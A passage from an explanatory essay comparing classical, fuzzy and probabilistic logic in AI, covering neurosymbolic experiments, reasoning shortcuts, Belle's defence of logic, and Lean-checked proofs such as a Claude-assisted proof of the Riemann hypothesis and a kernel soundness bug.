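| Gödel, inside | 64.2 | 36.5 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz, inside | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
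| Probability, in the loss | 97.3 | 83.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Product, in the loss | 97.4 | 88.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Network without rules | 97.5 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

The choice between probability and product logic made little difference, but putting the rules inside the system rather than in the loss made an enormous difference. With probability inside the system, the decline from 97.9% to 91.8% is about what misread digits alone would cause, since a network that reads 99% of digits correctly reads all eight digits of two four-digit numbers correctly 92% of the time. With the rules in the loss, the network had to learn addition as well as digit reading, and it failed once the numbers were long.

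Belle and Marcus observe that semantic loss and DeepProbLog compute slopes in much the same way. The table is consistent with this, because the large difference lies in how much of the task is left to the network. Belle and Marcus also warn that a trained network may not obey the rules in its loss function. Derkinderen and colleagues did not tune the balance between the rules and the rest of the loss, so better tuning might narrow the gap, but a penalty in the loss would still not guarantee that the network obeys the rules.

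A second task was to judge from images whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku was valid. With the rules built into the network, probability and product logic both scored 99.7% on average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks valid grids above invalid ones. Gödel logic, which had done poorly at addition, scored 99.2%. Łukasiewicz logic scored 50.0%, below the 52.7% of the network without rules. Derkinderen and colleagues attribute the failures of Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic mainly to vanishing slopes, the problem van Krieken and colleagues had analysed.

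Product logic did so well at addition partly because the different ways to reach a sum exclude one another, since an image cannot be both a 3 and an 8. Their probabilities can therefore be added. Product logic treats them as independent and subtracts an overlap that does not exist, but the amount is small. When Derkinderen and colleagues rewrote addition column by column, with carrying, product logic failed to find a good solution in two of ten runs with four-digit numbers and two of ten with ten-digit numbers. Its median accuracy for ten digits was still 85.2%, against 85.0% for probability.

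### What exact probabilities cost

Fuzzy logic is faster because it avoids the circuits needed to compute exact probabilities. These circuits can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. On DeepLog's fastest hardware, a probabilistic answer took about 0.6 microseconds for one-digit numbers and 54 milliseconds for four-digit numbers, almost 100,000 times as long.

But the running time depends on how the program is written. In the version with carrying, a batch of probabilistic answers took 5.2 milliseconds for one-digit numbers and only 6.1 milliseconds for ten-digit ones, though not every problem has a repeating structure like this. The quality of the software also matters. For three-digit numbers, DeepLog needed about 0.15 milliseconds per answer, while the original DeepProbLog needed 132.

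Fuzzy logic was not always faster in these tests. In the addition task, the alternatives already exclude one another, so probability needed no extra compilation and both logics used circuits of the same size. Product logic computes "or" as x + y − xy, which takes more steps than the x + y that probability uses here, and it needed 15.8 milliseconds per batch for ten-digit numbers. It also took about twice as long as probability to train on the Sudokus. Fuzzy evaluation should therefore save the most time where explanations overlap in complicated ways, which is also where its answers can differ most from the probabilities.

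Rules in the loss function are needed only during training, so the finished system runs as fast as an ordinary network, at about 0.4 milliseconds per batch.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can satisfy every rule and still learn the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. The clinic's rule "flu or a cold" treats the two illnesses alike, so if training swapped the outputs and the one labelled "flu" responded to colds, the rule would hold just as often. Belle and Marcus cite 2023 work by Marconato and colleagues as evidence that networks can learn properties other than the intended ones.

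The Sudoku test has the same weakness. A valid grid stays valid if all its 1s and 3s are swapped. Four digits allow 4! = 24 ways to match images with names, and the rules hold equally well under all of them. Derkinderen and colleagues note this symmetry. A network could therefore score 99.7% at judging grids while naming every digit wrongly.

Addition is safer, since two images of the same digit with a sum of 6 must both be 3s. But it is safe only if the training examples are varied enough. Suppose every training pair contained one even and one odd digit. A network could then read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, so that 4 + 7 became 5 + 6. Every training sum would still be correct, but the system would read a new pair such as 2 + 4 as 3 + 5 and answer 8.

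Switching between fuzzy logic and probability does not remove these shortcuts, because in both, the wrong concepts satisfy the rules as well as the right ones do. The staff need other information, such as a few diagnosed recordings. For the Sudokus, knowing the correct names of three digits would determine the fourth.

### Can the outputs be independent?

Semantic loss and DeepProbLog usually multiply the probabilities of separate outputs, which assumes the outputs are independent given the network's input. Researchers disagree about how much this assumption matters.

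The case against assuming independence is clearest when the staff know that each patient has exactly one of the two illnesses. If a recording is so noisy that the best estimate is 0.6 for flu and 0.4 for a cold, independent outputs give exactly one illness a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The slope of this probability is 0.2 for flu and −0.2 for a cold, so training on the rule pushes flu towards 1 and the cold towards 0. The network becomes certain of flu without new evidence. A distribution that gave "only flu" 0.6 and "only a cold" 0.4 would satisfy the rule completely and keep the uncertainty, but two independent outputs cannot represent it.

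Derkinderen and colleagues reply that additional facts and rules can express any dependence, as they can for ProbLog's basic facts. The staff could replace the output for a cold with two outputs, one for the probability of a cold if the patient has flu (here 0) and one for the probability if the patient doesn't (here 1). Or they could use one list of alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1, as DeepProbLog does for the digits.

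This answers the objection to the language, but not the objection to a network already built with one independent output per illness. The remedy is also hard to apply in full, because describing all the dependences among 30 illnesses would again take more than a billion numbers, this time for each patient. The staff would have to decide which dependences to leave out.

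## Were the complaints fair, and did they cause the change?

In a 2017 survey, Belle lists the complaints that logic is rigid, brittle and discrete, but rejects them as a misunderstanding. Belle argues that the critics attribute properties of logic's sentences to what those sentences describe: "the language is indeed rigid and discrete, but its worlds certainly need not be".

The reply is strongest against the complaint about discreteness. The formula for the clinic's fan speed is made of separate symbols, but an SMT solver can use it to prove that the speed changes smoothly with temperature. The complaints about rigidity and brittleness are harder to judge.

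### Two truth values inside the graded theories

Probability does not add a third truth value. In each of the 16 possible worlds of the clinic's ProbLog program, the patient either has a fever or does not, and 0.12185 is the total weight of the worlds with a fever. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, show how closely the definition of probability depends on classical logic. A function from sentences to numbers counts as a probability if it meets three conditions:

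- Every tautology gets 1 and every contradiction gets 0.
- If A entails B, then B gets at least as high a number as A.
- If A and B cannot both be true, the number for "A or B" is the sum of their two numbers.

Applying these conditions requires knowing which sentences entail or contradict which others. Classical logic is also a special case of the result, because a probability function that assigns only 0s and 1s is equivalent to one row of a truth table. Hosni and Landes add that classical logic is not the only possible foundation. The logician Jeff Paris proved that a modified form of a standard justification of probability also works for many other logics.

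Fuzzy logic adds truth values, but mathematicians prove its theorems using only two. To prove De Morgan's laws for fuzzy sets, Zadeh has to show that 1 − max(a, b) always equals min(1 − a, 1 − b). For example, if Ann is feverish to degree 0.4 and shivering to degree 0.3, both sides are 0.6. He checks the case where a is larger and the case where b is larger. This works because one grade either is larger than the other or is not. That is an instance of excluded middle, a law that fails for "feverish" under Zadeh's own operations.

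Another proof in the 1965 paper is by contradiction. Suppose the grade of "comfortable" at any temperature between two others is higher than the lower of their two grades. Then only one temperature can have the highest grade. If two temperatures shared it, a temperature halfway between them would have an even higher grade, which is impossible.

A fuzzy logician can accept all this, because statements about grades are precise even when the words being graded are vague. The proofs show that classical logic is good enough for the theory of vagueness, but they leave open whether it is good enough for vague records such as a nurse's notes.

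### Describing degrees and reasoning with them

That gap is the critics' best answer to Belle. The clinic's staff could write their ProbLog program in first-order logic, as sentences about 16 worlds and their weights. A classical reasoner could then prove that the probability of a fever is 0.12185. But the sentence "this patient has a fever" would appear in the knowledge base only as something with a probability. The reasoner would also have to derive that probability using general rules of proof, while ProbLog's solver calculates it from four yes-or-no questions.

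Reasoning in a probabilistic logic becomes harder as the language becomes more expressive. Delgrande and colleagues say that expressive probabilistic logics are generally "hopelessly undecidable". Belle and Marcus concede that these logics also handled large problems poorly, and that their designers largely did not address where the probabilities would come from.

In a longer defence of logic, Belle quotes a wider criticism from the neural-network researcher Terrence Sejnowski. Early AI researchers wrote their models by hand, and the models worked only in controlled settings, such as a world of identically painted blocks under fixed lighting. Sejnowski argues that "there may not be any low-dimensional model" that fits the real world. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to handwritten probabilistic programs and fuzzy rules, so it is not really about truth values.

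In the survey's closing sentence, Belle concedes that the language is rigid and discrete but does not mention brittleness. The survey's answer to the brittleness complaint is to store sentences about beliefs. In a framework that Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Hector Levesque published in 1999, each possible world specifies what would be true after every sequence of actions. Within a world, every statement is either true or false after each sequence, and the system's degrees of belief are weights on the worlds. When a robot measures its distance from a wall with a noisy sensor, the weights change without altering anything inside the worlds.

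Delgrande and colleagues mention the simpler device of attaching a time to each formula. "At 9:00 the staff expect Ann to have a fever" remains true after a thermometer shows at 9:05 that she has none, so the permanence of classical conclusions does no harm. But someone still has to specify how the expectations at 9:05 depend on those at 9:00 and the new reading, which requires a rule for either handling exceptions or updating probabilities.

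Both devices work because the system no longer stores "everyone with flu has a fever" as a plain fact. The complaint about brittleness is therefore a fair criticism of storing rough generalisations as if they had no exceptions, which was its main target, but not of what classical sentences can express.

In the longer paper, Belle also objects that critics narrow "logic" to classical logic and overlook fuzzy, modal and nonmonotonic logics. This is a good defence of logic as a field, but it concedes the complaint about classical logic, since a person who recommends fuzzy logic for the word "tall" agrees that two truth values are too few for it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote that learning by gradients is "difficult to reconcile with logic-based symbolic reasoning". Belle correctly replies that probabilistic and many-valued logics both supply gradients, but this reply too leaves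 the complaint standing for classical logic, because LeCun's remark remains true of rules that can only be true or false.

### Where people want a yes or no

Some users of logic would gain nothing from degrees. An engineer who verifies a chip or a program wants to know whether any input can make it break a requirement. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has a language called Cedar for rules about who may see or change which data. According to the website of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, AWS engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs are exact but cover only the model, so the evidence that the real software matches it comes from testing.

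Ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a subject, are another case. If an ontology classifies viral pneumonia as a kind of pneumonia and pneumonia as a lung disease, a search for patients with lung disease will find everyone whose record lists viral pneumonia. Delgrande and colleagues write that most work on ontologies uses description logics, which are largely fragments of first-order logic. Researchers compared many such fragments to see how much each could express and how hard it was to reason with. The web's standard ontology language, OWL, came out of this work.

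Exceptions cause few problems for these systems because the sentences in them are true by definition. For example, viral pneumonia is defined as a kind of pneumonia, but a definition can't guarantee that flu causes a fever.

Mathematical proof is the purest example. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Hales's examples include the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

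### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

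1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

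The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. The results use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Even small doubts about its parts would undermine an argument of this size. If each of those 1,484,729 items independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the probability that all were right would be only about 23%. If each were true to degree 0.999999, the Łukasiewicz "and" would give the whole collection degree 0. The proof avoids this because a checker either accepts or rejects each step, and no doubt or partial truth carries over from accepted steps.

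Exactness also makes errors in the checker itself very damaging. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which every sentence follows, just as Ann's broken leg followed from the clinic's contradiction. An outdated version of a second checker had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

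Their longer-term remedy was more classical logic. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency, assuming set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The new checker was one of those that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

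### Models that write and solvers that decide

In these proofs, Claude writes formulas and a program based on classical logic checks whether they hold. Other projects divide the work in a similar way. Belle and Marcus describe an earlier system, Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question from ordinary language into logical formulas and a solver computes the answer. According to Lean's website, people plan the work for Tau Ceti, a growing library of mathematics, while AI systems write and review the code and the kernel checks the proofs. OpenAI also formulated its entire solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

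The model can use any method, including guesswork, because the solver rejects wrong steps. This strictness, which critics called rigidity, is the reason for having the solver.

The solver does not check whether the formulas express what someone meant. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines 290 sets of code and reports that about 38 of them do not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that they did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the same paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. This is why two of the four grounds for certifying the Riemann proof concerned the statement rather than the steps. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in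 Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof to compare with it.

Even if a language model translated the clinic's rule "everyone with flu has a fever" perfectly and a solver reasoned from it without a mistake, the solver would still wrongly conclude that Ben, who has flu but no fever, has a fever. McCarthy admitted in 1958 that the logic would be faultless but that nobody could guarantee the premises.

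### What Zadeh wanted fuzzy sets for

The claim that the three properties of classical logic "forced" scientists to look at other logics has essentially one source, because Belle helped with the part of Delgrande and colleagues' manifesto that makes it. The manifesto's historical appendix lists different objections to first-order logic. Reasoning with it can be very slow or impossible to automate. Common sense proved hard to express in it, partly because of rules with exceptions. Marvin Minsky, among others, argued that it was a poor model of how the brain works. The problem with exceptions matches brittleness, but none of the objections is about the number of truth values.

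Zadeh's 1965 paper offers fuzzy sets as a tool mainly for pattern classification and information processing, not as a repair to McCarthy's knowledge bases. It cites a 1964 memorandum on pattern classification that Zadeh wrote with Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. One of the paper's main theorems is about separating two classes that may overlap, which is a classification problem. The paper mentions in a footnote that grades of membership could serve as truth values.

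Dissatisfaction with two-valued thinking, a version of the complaint about rigidity, did play a part from the start, but it was directed at the mathematics of engineering. Zadeh later recalled that he had been trained to believe set theory and two-valued logic were enough to analyse any system, and that he lost this belief in the early 1960s while writing a book on system theory. Gaines and Shaw similarly trace fuzzy set theory to the limits of classical system theory when people applied it to natural systems.

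In *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) instead interpret fuzzy logic as a response to a limit of probability. They argue that probability needs well-defined propositions and so cannot represent imprecise concepts. Zadeh's paper gives this reading some support because it contrasts the lack of sharp criteria with the presence of random variables. But their account is a philosophical reconstruction, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives at the time.

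Fuzzy logic spread for different reasons again. Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*, writes that in its first decade nobody expected the theory to succeed in applied science and technology. Zadeh expected it to matter for computing, the humanities and the social sciences. Watkins, in *The Applications of Fuzzy Logic in Japan*, dates the first major application to 1974, when Assilian and Mamdani built their controller. Probably few of the engineers involved, including Assilian and those who later applied fuzzy control to cement kilns, had a view on bivalence; they needed machines that worked.

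Fuzzy logic reached logic programming later. Prade's 2024 history, *L'IA symbolique et le dépassement de la logique classique* ("Symbolic AI and going beyond classical logic"), cites a fuzzy version of Prolog from 1985, twenty years after Zadeh's paper. It describes logic programming and knowledge representation as two streams of research with largely different concerns, which met on topics such as nonmonotonic and many-valued logics. The move away from classical logic was therefore not made by a single community that had used it and found it inadequate.

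### How probability and logic came together

Probabilistic logic is much older than AI. Hosni and Landes point out that logic and probability began together as mathematical theories of reasoning in the mid-nineteenth century, when George Boole wrote a book on both. Boole noticed that the available information may determine only the limits of a probability. More than a century later, Nilsson's logic gave only such limits for the probability of Ann's fever.

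Much of the early AI work on uncertainty came from medicine, where doctors have to act before they know all the facts. The first diagnostic programs already used probabilities. MYCIN's designers then invented certainty factors to avoid the assumptions behind those programs, so the dissatisfaction at that step was with probability. Work on uncertainty also came from the need to make decisions. Hosni and Landes trace the link between probability and choice back at least to Christiaan Huygens, who analysed the expected value of gambles in the seventeenth century. The clinic faces the same kind of choice when it decides which patients to isolate.

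Bayesian networks removed the main practical obstacle by reducing the number of probabilities people had to supply. Belle's survey adds that a program can learn both the probabilities and the arrows from data, so nobody has to know the whole model in advance. Neural networks later succeeded for similar reasons, which Belle and Marcus identify as better designs and training methods, larger datasets and graphics processors.

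Some evidence supports the manifesto's account. In the longer paper, Belle writes that much research on learning and uncertainty moved away from logic because classical logic traditionally did not represent statements of probability. Hosni and Landes, who are independent of Belle, write that expert systems forced logicians to take seriously the idea that reasoning might not rest on two-valued logic. They connect this pressure with the later study of fuzzy, nonmonotonic and other logics.

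Robotics is the clearest case. In the late 1960s, a robot called Shakey planned its movements between rooms from an explicit store of knowledge. Delgrande and colleagues report that such methods then played almost no role in robotics for a long time, mainly because researchers first had to solve problems such as safe navigation in unknown surroundings. Probabilistic methods brought the breakthrough in the mid-1990s and led to museum-guide robots such as Rhino and Minerva. This fits the complaint about noisy measurements well. But Rhino also used Golog, a logic-based language, to control its high-level behaviour, so its designers added probability without giving up logic.

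The languages that combine rules with probabilities came partly from researchers who turned to logic to fix a weakness in Bayesian networks. The networks could not state general rules, so these researchers borrowed variables and relations from logic. David Poole and Taisuke Sato instead began with logic programs and added probabilities in the 1990s.

Classical logic's discreteness most clearly forced a change in the most recent step, when researchers wanted to train neural networks with rules. Rules that are only true or false give gradient descent no slope to follow, so researchers had to attach a degree of truth or a probability to them. Elsewhere people had a choice, and many kept two truth values. Description logics, automated planning and answer set programming all grew while fuzzy and probabilistic logics were spreading, and Delgrande and colleagues report that the role of propositional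 logic has been growing too, thanks to much faster solvers.
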